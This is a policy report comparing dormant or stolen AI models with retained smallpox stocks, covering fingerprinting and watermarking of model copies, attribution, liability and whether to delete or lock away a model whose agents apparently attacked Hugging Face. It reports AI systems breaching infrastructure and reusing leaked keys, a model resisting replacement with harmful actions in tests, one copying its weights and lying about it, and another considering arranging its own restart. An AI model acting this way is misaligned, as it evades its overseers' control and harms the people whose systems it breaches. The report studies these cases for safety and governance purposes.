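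Another approach repeats the last part of the model's training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the suspect text a higher probability than the retrained versions do. This needs only a few hundred tokens of text. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the typical probability of getting such a result by chance was about 0.14%, though the results varied widely. But repeating even 1% of a frontier model's training would be expensive. In tests on very small models, the method also stopped working after someone trained the suspect model further on about 1% as much data as its original training used.

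### Tracing a leaked copy

None of these methods can show which copy of a model somebody revived. Two copies of the same file have the same weights, give the same range of answers and carry the same traces of training order. To trace a leak, the developer has to make the copies different before handing them out.

A developer can make copies of a model traceable by training each one to give its own combination of answers to a set of secret questions. Ten questions with two possible answers each allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, one for each of up to 1,024 copies. If a copy leaks, the developer asks it the questions and looks up who received the copy with those answers.

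Further training may change some of the answers. If each has a 20% chance of changing, all ten stay the same only 11% of the time. If the developer instead uses nine questions for each of the ten choices and goes by the majority, it recovers the whole combination 82% of the time, though this takes 90 questions instead of ten.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) uses a related idea, spreading a coded pattern over many answers. The pattern remained readable in every test after further training. It also survived merging, a process that combines the weights of several models and that erased several older kinds of mark. *KinGuard* (2026) found that one older method, which trains a model to give a fixed reply to a secret trigger, lost its mark completely after modest further training, and that another became unreliable. KinGuard's own method, which teaches the model a body of knowledge instead of a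 single reply, left a mark that lasted better. Both papers compare their own method with competing ones, so they may overstate its advantage, but both found that the simplest marks are fragile.

Marking many copies one at a time could be slow. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) avoids training each copy separately by generating the weight changes from a piece of text. Nearly all the marked versions it tested with 3 or 7 billion parameters kept their mark after further training, while those with half a billion did slightly worse.

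These results mostly concern people who modify a model for ordinary reasons. Somebody trying to remove a mark would find it easier with two copies that have different marks, because comparing the files would show where the marks might be.

Even a mark that can't be removed helps only if the developer added it before the copy was stolen. Marks are also little help with a published model, because everyone downloads the same file. If a mark leads to a partner company, it shows that the partner's copy leaked, but not whether an employee sold it or a hacker took it.

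### A model missing from the list

LLMmap's most accurate version always picks its answer from a fixed list of models. If the real model isn't on the list, the answer will be wrong, and it may look just like a correct one. Retired private models are especially likely to be missing, because outsiders can't obtain them to add to the list.

Pasquini and colleagues built another version that can learn to recognise a new model from a sample of its answers, without retraining the neural network. It was right 81.2% of the time for models added this way. They also trained a separate test to decide whether a model was on the list, and it was right about 82% of the time. That isn't accurate enough for a wide search. If an investigator checks 1,000 services, ten of which run an unlisted model, and the test is 82% accurate for both listed and unlisted models, it will flag about eight of those ten and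 178 of the others. Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged services would have an unlisted model.

Every method also depends on something the developer kept.

| Method | What the investigator needs from the suspect | What the developer must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions | Answers to about eight questions | The model's answers to the same questions |
| Comparing answers | Many answers to the same prompts | A large sample of answers, or a working copy |
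| Comparing weights | The weights | The weights |
| Training order, by questioning | Responses to thousands of texts | The training data, in order |
| Training order, from text alone | From a few hundred to millions of tokens | The training data in order and, for short texts, the model and a late training checkpoint |
| Planted mark | Answers to the secret questions | The questions and a list of who received each copy |

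A developer that plans to delete a model could first save its answers to LLMmap's questions. But if the operator of a stolen copy blocks those questions, the investigator needs new ones, and a working copy of the original model to answer them for comparison. Deleting the last official copy therefore makes stolen copies harder to identify. The training-order test is a partial exception, because the version that works by questioning the suspect model needs the training data but not the original model.

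The reference copy also has to be usable. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They had the transcripts, but an investigator trying to match an unknown agent to an inaccessible model would need the developer to run the comparison.

A developer might be reluctant to help, because a match could expose it to blame or force it to reveal what it trained on. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose the order of only part of the training data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can run the test themselves. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the developer would have to agree, and an investigator would first have to guess which developer to ask.

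### Finding the person

Investigators of ordinary hacking examine the malicious program, the servers, domain names and accounts the attacker used, payments, and records of who had access. The program alone can mislead them. When Turla took over old Andromeda infections, the malware pointed to a criminal group whose alleged leader police had arrested years earlier.

Infrastructure can also lead investigators to the wrong person. The storage account that linked the two Hugging Face investigations belonged to an outsider whose credentials had been exposed on the internet. The agents also worked through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. Without OpenAI's records, police following either trail could have ended up at a bystander. OpenAI was willing to compare evidence and admit responsibility, but a criminal would not be.

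Tracing payments should be more useful against a revived model than against most malware, because a large model needs expensive hardware. Renting this hardware normally leaves an invoice and a card number or cryptocurrency transfer, and perhaps identity documents. Rental payments won't lead to the operator if the model runs on a hijacked server or is small enough to run on the operator's own graphics card.

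Access records help most when few people have had access to the model. If 40 employees could open an archived file and the logs show that six copied it, investigators have six people to interview. If the model is public, like Stable Diffusion 1.5, even identifying it with certainty would hardly narrow the search.

Resellers can hide who is using a model even when it runs on its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who gave no transparent information about their identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs they studied. Four of the 17 had closed by the time they finished writing. If an attacker uses a reseller that passes requests to the real model, the developer sees the reseller's account rather than the attacker's, and the reseller may have closed before anyone asks for its records.

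### Who answers for a revived agent

Responsibility was unusually clear in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had run the agents on its own servers for its own test. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the intrusion would raise questions about liability, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent would matter most in a criminal case, since serious offences generally require it, while a victim suing for negligence would not normally have to prove it.

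The person who revives a copy is usually the obvious one to hold responsible, because they chose to run it and decided how to monitor it. Whoever let the file leak may also be responsible. Making a developer pay for harm done with stolen weights seems fair if it ignored obvious security problems, and would give it a reason to guard its archive. It seems harsher if the developer took good precautions and a skilled intelligence service stole the weights anyway. It is harder to judge how responsible the developer of an open-weight model is, because it chose to let strangers run the model but can't supervise them.

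If another AI agent started the copy, it makes sense to hold that agent's operator responsible. This requires a reliable link between the agent and a person, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identification. They compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are.

An "A-corp" is a proposed type of company run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people. The owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. The law would treat an action, such as signing a contract or spending the company's money, as the company's own only if it carried the certificate. Investigators could trace a harmful certified action to the owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. A victim could also sue the company itself, and so might recover money from it even if the owners did nothing wrong.

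This would work reasonably well for a company that revives an archived model and registers the agent, because a victim would know whom to sue. It would help less against a thief, who has no reason to register and doesn't need a valid contract to break into a computer. If hosting companies refused to deal with uncertified agents, an unregistered one would have more trouble renting servers, but a missing certificate would not reveal who had started it. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss making A-corps compulsory, but criminals could ignore that rule too.

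If a company stopped an agent without cancelling its certificate, someone who revived the agent with its stored records could act in the company's name. Investigators would then contact the company first, and it would have to show that somebody else had restarted the agent.

The owner of a hijacked machine, by contrast, may not know that the model is there. They would be hard to blame for harm it did before anyone told them, but much easier to blame if they were told and left it running.

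## The smallpox stocks: keep or destroy

Two laboratories still hold live smallpox virus, almost fifty years after the last natural case. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) set its policy, decided to destroy the stocks in June 1999, but it has postponed their destruction ever since.

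Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, according to WHO's *Smallpox*. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, puts the death toll at about 300 million in the 20th century alone. The smallpox virus, variola, infects only people, so vaccination could eliminate it. The last known natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. After that, an outbreak could start only from a stored sample or, once the technology existed, from a synthetic virus.

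### From many laboratories to two

In the 1970s dozens of laboratories had smallpox samples, and one laboratory probably caused the last known death from the disease. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill in August 1978 and died a month later. Official investigators thought the virus had travelled through an air duct, but a later court case cast doubt on this, and nobody has established the route. Parker had been vaccinated twelve years earlier, evidently too long ago to protect her.

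The accident gave laboratories a strong reason to give up their samples. Four countries kept the virus for research, but by 1984 South Africa and England had transferred or destroyed their stocks, according to DomPrep. That left the United States and the Soviet Union. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that South Africa still had cloned pieces of the virus's DNA, which it destroyed in front of witnesses in January 2014.

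### Deadlines that kept moving

In May 1999, a month before the deadline, the Assembly postponed destruction for the first time, allowing research on the stocks to continue until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). In 2002 the research was unfinished, and the Assembly extended it again without setting a date. In its resolution, *Smallpox eradication* (2002), the Assembly promised a new date once research results "allow consensus to be reached". Requiring consensus made it easy for a few determined countries, including the two that held the virus, to block a date.

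| Year | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Set destruction for June 1999 |
| 1999 | Allowed the stocks to remain until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Extended this with no new date |
| 2007 | Required inspections every two years and a major review in 2010 |
| 2011 | Reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, and put off the date |
| 2016 | Asked its advisers to reconsider the need for live virus |
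| 2019 | Discussed up to five more years of research |
| 2024 | Endorsed keeping the virus, with a review by 2029 |

The 2011 meeting was the most openly divided. An expert review that WHO commissioned in 2010 had concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose, Asher reports. The United States and Russia backed a plan to wait until 2016 to discuss a destruction date, and Iran led the opposition, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition* counted 27 countries behind the American position and seven behind Iran's. As a compromise, the Assembly agreed to take up the question in 2014. That year it faced the same question about a timetable, along with new concern about synthetic biology, according to People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*.

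In 1999, countries that wanted to keep the virus had to justify each delay in destroying it. By 2024 the default had become retention. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the expert committee that oversees the research now advises by consensus that the laboratories should keep the virus. The retention, originally described as temporary, has lasted more than 27 years beyond the first deadline for destruction.

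### Why the danger grew in storage

The frozen virus has not changed, but fewer people are immune to it now that routine vaccination has ended. The old vaccine sometimes caused serious side effects, and once the disease was disappearing, that risk no longer justified vaccinating everyone. The United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and most other countries had stopped by the early 1980s.

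Suppose one smallpox case infects five other people when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects 5 × (1 − p) others on average. If 80% are immune, each case infects one other person, and the outbreak doesn't grow. About 70% of people alive today were born after 1980, so at most 30% have any protection from routine vaccination, and each case would infect at least 3.5 others. At a rate of 3.5, one case would lead to about 525 new cases in the fifth round of infection, compared with one if 80% were immune. To stop the growth, health workers would have to prevent 71% of infections.

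People with smallpox become infectious only after a fever develops, and vaccination within a few days of exposure can prevent the disease. In a new outbreak, health workers could therefore isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts, which is how they eradicated smallpox in its last strongholds. But WHO's *根除天花* (2024), a report to its Executive Board, notes that more people now have weakened immune systems, partly because of HIV, and that existing countermeasures might not contain a more infectious virus of this family.

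In the formula for the risk of a dormant copy, the harm from a revival therefore rises with time in storage, at least until vaccines and drugs improve enough to offset the loss of immunity. In 2019 countries held an estimated 600–700 million doses of smallpox vaccine, roughly one for every twelve to fourteen people alive today. WHO's own reserve in Switzerland was only 2.7 million doses in early 2024, and governments had pledged about 28 million more. This may be enough if health workers catch an outbreak early and vaccinate only contacts.

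The doses may not reach people in time. WHO's advisers complained that countries did not share vaccines and drugs fairly when mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread around the world in 2022. The United States might also struggle to produce enough tests, vaccines and treatments, according to CIDRAP's *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*.

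### Do researchers still need the live virus?

The main reason for keeping the variola virus is to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. The need is weakest for vaccines, because they are made from vaccinia, a related virus. In 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought vaccine research needed no live variola beyond the studies already approved. They were divided over whether developing tests still required it. Most thought researchers still needed live virus to develop drugs, and they wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which the United States had approved that July.

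The second drug, brincidofovir, received US approval in 2021. At its November meeting, the committee noted that with two drugs approved, the research programme was meeting its objectives (WHO, 2022). In October 2023 the committee concluded that live variola was still essential, though this progress should have weakened the case for keeping the virus. It expected safety problems to limit the use of brincidofovir. Russia had approved another drug, NIOCH-14, but it works much like tecovirimat. A few mpox patients who needed long treatment had developed resistance to tecovirimat, so doctors might need several drugs at once in a smallpox outbreak.

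These are good reasons to want more drugs, but weaker reasons to keep variola. Researchers can't ethically infect people with smallpox to test a treatment, so US regulators judged tecovirimat's effectiveness from studies of animals infected with related viruses. Experiments with live variola are a useful additional check that a drug works against variola itself, but regulators could decide to do without them.

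No one has defined how much research would be enough. In 2012 the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, complained that the number of live-virus projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero (People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*). Third World Network's *Smallpox eradication* (2012) argued that destruction had become more urgent. The committee assessed ten projects in 2018 and twelve in 2023. It may have had sound reasons to approve each of them, but the two laboratories that hold the virus have permanent representatives on the committee and an obvious interest in continuing the work.

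The mpox outbreak strengthened the argument for the research programme. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) counts 124,753 confirmed cases and 272 deaths in 128 countries between 2022 and 2024. Many countries used vaccines and drugs developed for smallpox, and at the 2024 Assembly member states gave this as a reason to continue the research. The vaccines were probably more valuable than the drugs, since a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported in 2024 that the drug tecovirimat did not make patients' lesions heal any faster. The outbreak showed that preparing for smallpox had wider benefits, but it did not show that future benefits depend on keeping variola, since researchers can also study mpox directly.

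### Forgotten vials and hidden stocks

Destroying the official stocks would leave undeclared samples intact. In 2014, staff preparing to move a Food and Drug Administration laboratory off the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found 16 vials from the 1950s in a storage room, according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage*. Some were labeled "variola". WHO reports that six contained smallpox virus DNA and that the virus in all six was still viable after about sixty years. One contained a previously unknown strain. CDC sequenced the samples and then destroyed them in front of witnesses.

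People forgot smallpox samples on one of the world's best-known medical campuses, so they could probably have forgotten others elsewhere. Supporters of retention therefore say that the world must be ready for an outbreak even if both official collections are destroyed. Opponents can reply that this is a reason to search old freezers and stockpile vaccine, but not to keep the samples in Atlanta and Novosibirsk, because the first patients in an outbreak would supply live virus. However, developing a drug takes years, so a programme that began with the first patient would be too late for that outbreak.

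Secret military stocks would be worse than forgotten ones. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said that the Soviet Union was developing smallpox as a weapon while it helped to lead the eradication campaign. According to *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), US intelligence has assessed that Russia probably still hides some virus for military use. If so, destroying the declared stocks would leave the most worrying one in place. The declared stocks are presumably the best guarded, but staff thaw and handle that virus for research, which doesn't happen with a forgotten vial.

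### Making the virus again

Destroying every sample of the smallpox virus would once have eliminated it permanently. That changed as scientists learned to build viruses from synthetic DNA. In 2016 a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, told WHO's advisers that it had made horsepox this way. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox not known to cause serious illness in people. The team published the work in January 2018.

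Evans's team said that horsepox might provide a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that safer vaccines already existed, and that publishing the work could help somebody trying to make smallpox. Supporters argued that experts already knew such work was possible, so governments needed to face the risk openly. They had a point, since another WHO expert group had concluded in 2015 that synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning. But the critics' concern about publishing the details was still reasonable, even if the result surprised few specialists, because the details gave others an example to follow.

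Synthesis weakens the case for keeping the stocks, because a government that destroyed its virus could have it made again if needed. It also weakens the case for destroying them, because destruction no longer guarantees that the virus is gone. Which effect matters more depends on who can make the virus. If only a few skilled, closely watched laboratories can, destroying the official stocks still keeps it from nearly everyone else, but this protection weakens as the skill spreads.

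The COVID-19 pandemic gave both sides another example. WHO's advisory committee noted that scientists in one country had reconstructed the coronavirus from its published genetic sequence before that country had reported a case, which helped them develop tests quickly. The reconstruction also showed that a sequence can be a practical substitute for a sample.

WHO prohibits attempts to make live variola from DNA, and no laboratory except the two repositories may hold more than 20% of its genome. These rules are recommendations, which each country has to put into its own laws. If the stocks were destroyed, the rules would need an exception for any government that later wanted to recreate the virus for research, and agreeing on who could use it might be as hard as agreeing on a destruction date.

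### Accidents and inspections

Both official repositories now use laboratories of the highest safety level, where staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply, so comparing them with Birmingham in 1978 is unfair. Their good record is still only limited evidence of safety. Two collections kept since 1984 amount to about 84 laboratory-years without a known escape. If the true chance of an escape were 1% per laboratory per year, there would still be a 43% chance of such a record, and a 33% chance of at least one escape in the next twenty years. The record is also consistent with a rate a hundred times lower.

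A long-term storage freezer at CDC broke down in April 2021, and staff kept the smallpox samples in another freezer until August, according to *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection*. They followed the established procedure and informed WHO. At VECTOR, a gas explosion injured a worker in 2019, though Russian authorities said there were no dangerous agents in the room. Neither incident released smallpox, but both show that high-security laboratories also depend on ordinary equipment and need building repairs.

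The Assembly requires an inspection of each repository every two years, but WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists visits to VECTOR in early 2019 and October 2023, a gap of four years and eight months. The pandemic had delayed the inspection, and WHO then planned it for December 2021. Inspectors usually come after the laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for maintenance. They can then enter areas that are otherwise difficult to reach, but they generally don't see people working with live virus.

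The United States' withdrawal from WHO, completed on 22 January 2026, has created a new uncertainty. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) said that any remaining coordination would be limited to carrying out the withdrawal. WHO inspectors nevertheless visited CDC from 27 April to 1 May. They found sustained compliance with international standards and no problems requiring immediate correction, but identified some areas for improvement and asked for an action plan (WHO, 2026).

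The inspections have survived the withdrawal for now, despite some experts' fears, but the next is not due until 2028. WHO is also not responsible for running the laboratory, and wrote after its 2017 inspection that safe storage and research remained CDC's responsibility.

Inspectors visited VECTOR in November 2025. Earlier that year, Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, warned that the United States needed to belong to WHO to inspect the Russian laboratory. Evans, who has twice inspected the CDC facility, thought that leaving WHO might not make a leak more likely, and that cooperation mainly improves the research and reduces suspicion of secret work.

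That suspicion remains a problem in Russia. After a laboratory worker died at another institute, an anti-plague centre in Siberia, Russian officials said there was no risk of an epidemic, but WHO and the United States called for more openness. *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency* (Chernova, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reported the dispute in October. The case didn't involve smallpox, but it suggests that a clean inspection at VECTOR would not by itself settle foreign doubts about what happens elsewhere.

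### The influenza that returned in 1977

The main example of an old stock apparently causing a pandemic is H1N1 influenza, which had disappeared from people in 1957, when another type replaced it. In 1977 it reappeared in northern China, then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread around the world. Genetic tests showed that the 1977 virus was nearly identical to strains from about 1950. Influenza normally changes every year, so a virus that had been spreading among people for 27 years should have been quite different.

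The outbreak mostly affected people under about 26, because many older people had caught H1N1 before it disappeared. After twenty years without the virus, a generation had little or no immunity. The same loss of immunity has made smallpox more dangerous, though influenza is a much milder disease.

A natural explanation would require the virus to have survived almost unchanged, for example in ice. Nobody has found such a source, and influenza in animals also evolves. Most scientists therefore think that people had kept the virus in a laboratory, but they disagree about how it got out.

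The 1977 H1N1 virus may have infected a laboratory worker. WHO discounted this at the time because laboratories in the area said they had not kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. Those assurances are hard to check, and the laboratories had a reason to deny an accident. The virus may instead have come from a trial of a live vaccine that was not weak enough. Governments had a new interest in H1N1 vaccines after swine influenza broke out at an American army base in 1976. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, find a vaccine trial or a related experiment more likely than a simple laboratory accident. The virus appeared in several places in China at nearly the same time, and some samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, as weakened vaccine strains often do. A Chinese virologist also reportedly told an American colleague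 about vaccine trials involving thousands of military recruits.

A deliberate attack is a third possibility, but a mild virus that spread through the attackers' own population would have been a very poor weapon.

The vaccine explanation seems the most plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. In both likely explanations, somebody took the virus out of storage to work with it. For smallpox, this suggests that research may pose more danger than the frozen samples. Governments could therefore keep the stocks frozen and stop all work with live virus. That would end the drug research, which is the main reason for keeping the stocks, but the samples would still be available if an outbreak made them necessary.

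### What an escape might cost

*A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette, Boer and colleagues, 2003) gives some idea of how the risks compare. It estimated deaths in the United States under several scenarios, including 7 from a laboratory escape and 54,728 from a highly successful attack on airports. These estimates assume that health workers would vaccinate contacts and isolate patients effectively, and they use figures for spread from European and North American outbreaks after the Second World War.

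These figures were meant to help decide whom to vaccinate before an attack, but they also allow a rough comparison of the risks of keeping and destroying the stocks. Suppose that further research with live variola would prevent 10% of the deaths in a large attack, or about 5,470, which is as many as 780 laboratory escapes would cause. Keeping the virus would then save lives unless an escape were at least 780 times as likely as a large attack. If the research prevented only 1% of the deaths, the threshold would be 78 times.

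The comparison is very sensitive to rare disasters. If one escape in a thousand led to a pandemic that killed a million people, the expected deaths per escape would rise from 7 to about 1,007, and the ratio would fall from 780 to about five. Such an event is hard to dismiss after the H1N1 pandemic, even though smallpox spreads less easily than influenza and has an effective vaccine.

The calculation also assumes that the stocks can't be the source of the attack. A thief or a government could take virus from an official collection and use it as a weapon, which adds to the risk of keeping it. But the largest uncertainty is probably how much the remaining research would add to the vaccines and drugs that countries already have. After more than two decades of extensions, supporters of the research should be able to estimate this better than they have.

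### Would destruction set an example?

Some advocates of destruction worry less about a leak than about the example set by keeping the virus. Two powerful countries still hold a virus that everyone else has agreed to give up, which makes it harder for them to tell others that possessing it is unacceptable. If WHO members destroyed every known stock, any later discovery of smallpox in a laboratory would point to negligence or a crime. The Assembly could also have asked countries to make possession a serious offence.

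The Soviet programme is strong evidence that a government willing to hide smallpox would not be embarrassed by other countries destroying their stocks. A norm against keeping the virus could still lead some scientists and officials to refuse to work on a secret stock, or to report it. Alibek told the Americans about the Soviet programme, but only after it had operated for many years.

Keeping the virus can also encourage false accusations. The Scientist's *Destroy All Samples of the Smallpox Virus*, an opinion article from the 2022 mpox outbreak, argued that the American samples were secure but still harmed national security because they made the country vulnerable to disinformation. Destroying the samples would remove one basis for such claims but probably wouldn't stop them, since governments can spread false stories about laboratories that don't have smallpox. The American withdrawal from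 WHO has made the article's argument somewhat stronger, because outside inspection was one of the better answers to the accusations.

### Rinderpest: sequence, then destroy

Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle, is the only other disease that people have eradicated. International organisations declared it gone in 2011. The Pirbright Institute in England had one of the largest collections of the virus, with roughly 3,000 samples. Its scientists sequenced the samples to keep the genetic information available, and destroyed the last of the collection in June 2019.

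Pirbright's decision was easier than the one facing CDC and VECTOR. Rinderpest doesn't infect people and has never had smallpox's importance as a weapon. Pirbright also didn't need a rival laboratory to act at the same time. Other approved laboratories still had rinderpest virus, so Pirbright was only reducing the number of places it could escape from. Even so, the institute judged that the sequences were enough and gave up a collection that might have had some scientific value.

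The same approach could work for much of the smallpox collection. CDC has already used it for the six vials from Maryland. In November 2021, 88 samples at VECTOR and 15 at CDC still needed sequencing, and both laboratories said they could finish within two years. Almost two years later, WHO's advisers were still asking them to complete the work and publish the results.

Sequencing would preserve most of what the samples can reveal about the virus's history, but scientists can't test a drug directly on a sequence. The laboratories could keep a few well-studied strains for drug tests and destroy the rest. This would barely reduce the danger from an escape, since one strain is enough to start an outbreak, but it would leave fewer vials to guard and count, and make eventually destroying the last ones a smaller step. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* still calls for destroying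 all the samples, pointing out that the inspectors keep finding things to improve.

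## Deleting, locking away or keeping a dangerous AI model

OpenAI appears to have kept the research model that carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face. On 28 July OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and ended research access to it. It did not announce a deletion then or in its longer accounts in August.

Locking the model away took longer than the announcement suggests. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had locked down the weights of a family of related research models by 23 July, and on 25 July they stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, the day after the announcement and nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack, they found and shut down another checkpoint (a version saved during training) that had been receiving little traffic. Even a company searching its own computers can therefore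 overlook a copy. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a quarantine, which is fair, since a quarantine can end. The technical report says OpenAI decides whether to re-enable models one workload at a time, with network and prompt limits, monitoring and review. It doesn't say whether the model behind the attack could return this way. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training behind stronger barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment, but none for models the company has taken out of use. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any change in the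 status of the model behind the attack by early December.

### What OpenAI gains by keeping it

The model is evidence, and a company that expects a court case normally has to preserve relevant material. Hugging Face had gone to the police before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. But the transcripts would probably matter more in court than the weights, because they record what the agents did, while the weights can only show what the model tends to do.

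For safety research, the weights matter more. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave out the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Transcripts can't settle that, because somebody has to run the model in those circumstances and observe what it does. OpenAI has run similar experiments since the attack. It built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the scaffold and instructions it uses for ChatGPT.

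But OpenAI had blocked its own researchers as well as the outside investigators from querying the model. While the block lasts, OpenAI carries the risk of keeping the model and gets little of the research benefit. The block may be sensible for a few months while OpenAI builds a safer place to run experiments, but it would be harder to defend after several years with no experiments.

A working copy would also help investigators recognise a stolen one. This would require very little access, since a few trusted staff could run the comparison on request.

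### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly and, from then on, every model it deploys for significant internal use. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. Storage is cheap. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, 1,000 GB costs about $20 a month. Keeping a model available to customers costs far more, which is why Anthropic still retires models.

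Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models partly because the prospect of replacement makes some models misbehave. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the test left it no other option. A model that expects its developer to keep its weights may have less reason to resist retirement.

Promising to preserve a model's weights could help a little, but it depends on what the model is trying to protect. Opus 4 objected most strongly to being replaced by a model that did not share its values, and keeping Opus 4's weights would not stop the replacement from acting on different values. In a test that Fortune (2026) describes, Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its weights to another server and then lied about it. The researchers had strongly instructed the models they tested to pursue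 a goal, and preserving the weights would not have achieved that goal either. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model working as a researcher's assistant had considered arranging its own restart after reading in a Slack conversation that its instance would be shut down for a system update. The shutdown affected only that instance, so a promise about the weights would have been irrelevant.

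A promise of preservation could even encourage trouble, because a patient model that expects to be run again may have a reason to leave notes or credentials for its future self. There is no good evidence on how often either effect would occur, so the shutdown argument seems too weak to decide the question by itself.

Anthropic also mentions the possible welfare of models, which it calls its most speculative reason. If models have interests, keeping a copy makes it possible to act on them later, and a copy presumably doesn't suffer while it isn't running. This is a reason to keep the file, but not to make it easy to run. Anthropic interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models.

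Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, and it has stayed available to paying users. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the company's commitment to preserve model weights as going beyond anything at other laboratories, and asked for practical ways to preserve access too. Access to an old model adds little risk when newer ones have long surpassed it, but the commitment makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

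The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger security once a model crossed certain thresholds of ability. If Anthropic could not provide that security, even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights, though it expected this to happen rarely. The preservation promise, made a year later, could have conflicted with this rule over the models that were hardest to protect. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up its unilateral commitments to pause, which had also tied fixed responses to fixed thresholds, so it would be optimistic to count on a deletion now.

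Anthropic's preservation promise might not cover a prototype like OpenAI's. Only a few OpenAI staff used the prototype, for research, which may not count as significant internal use. Anthropic could therefore probably delete an equivalent model without breaking the promise.

### Why deletion is still attractive

A deleted model can't be stolen, misused by an employee or brought back by a later management. The temptation to use the model again may be the most likely of these risks to matter, though theft is the most familiar. OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, qualities that contributed to the attack but are also useful in a commercial product. Every improvement in monitoring will give somebody at OpenAI a better argument for trying the model again, and some of those arguments will be right. But the company may not stay cautious when it is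 behind a competitor and the model looks like a quick way to catch up.

A company's managers can promise to leave the weights alone, but they can't bind their successors. A new owner could change the policy, and if the company went bankrupt, its creditors might want to sell the weights. Anthropic's promise lasts only for the lifetime of the company and leaves open what happens to the weights afterwards.

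Deleting one model removes less danger if related models remain. The research model whose agents reused the attackers' leftover keys on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release, though the two models differed in the later stages of training. OpenAI could hardly have deleted the whole family. A deleted model may also have produced training data for other models, but Wijk and colleagues did not have the scope to investigate this. And OpenAI would still have the methods and data to train a similar model, though at considerable cost.

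### Locking the weights away

A developer that keeps a dangerous model can make it hard to reach. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described five levels of security for model weights, defined by the attackers each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the second skilled individual hackers, and the third criminal groups and disloyal employees. The fourth should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth should withstand those states' highest-priority operations. RAND did not think any company could achieve the fifth level at the time without help from governments.

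An archived model should be much easier to protect than one in daily use. Customers need a connection to a working model, and engineers need to update it, so attackers have several ways in. Nobody needs quick access to a withdrawn model, so the developer can copy it to a disk or tape and keep that in a vault, disconnected from every network. An AI agent in the data centre then can't start the model, however good it is at hacking, unless it persuades a person to fetch the copy.

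A thief can physically carry away a model stored offline. A single modern tape cartridge fits in a coat pocket and holds about 18,000 GB, enough for roughly 18 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. The cap on outgoing data that might catch a theft over the network doesn't prevent this. The vault needs guards, two-person access and an inventory, as a store of smallpox virus does.

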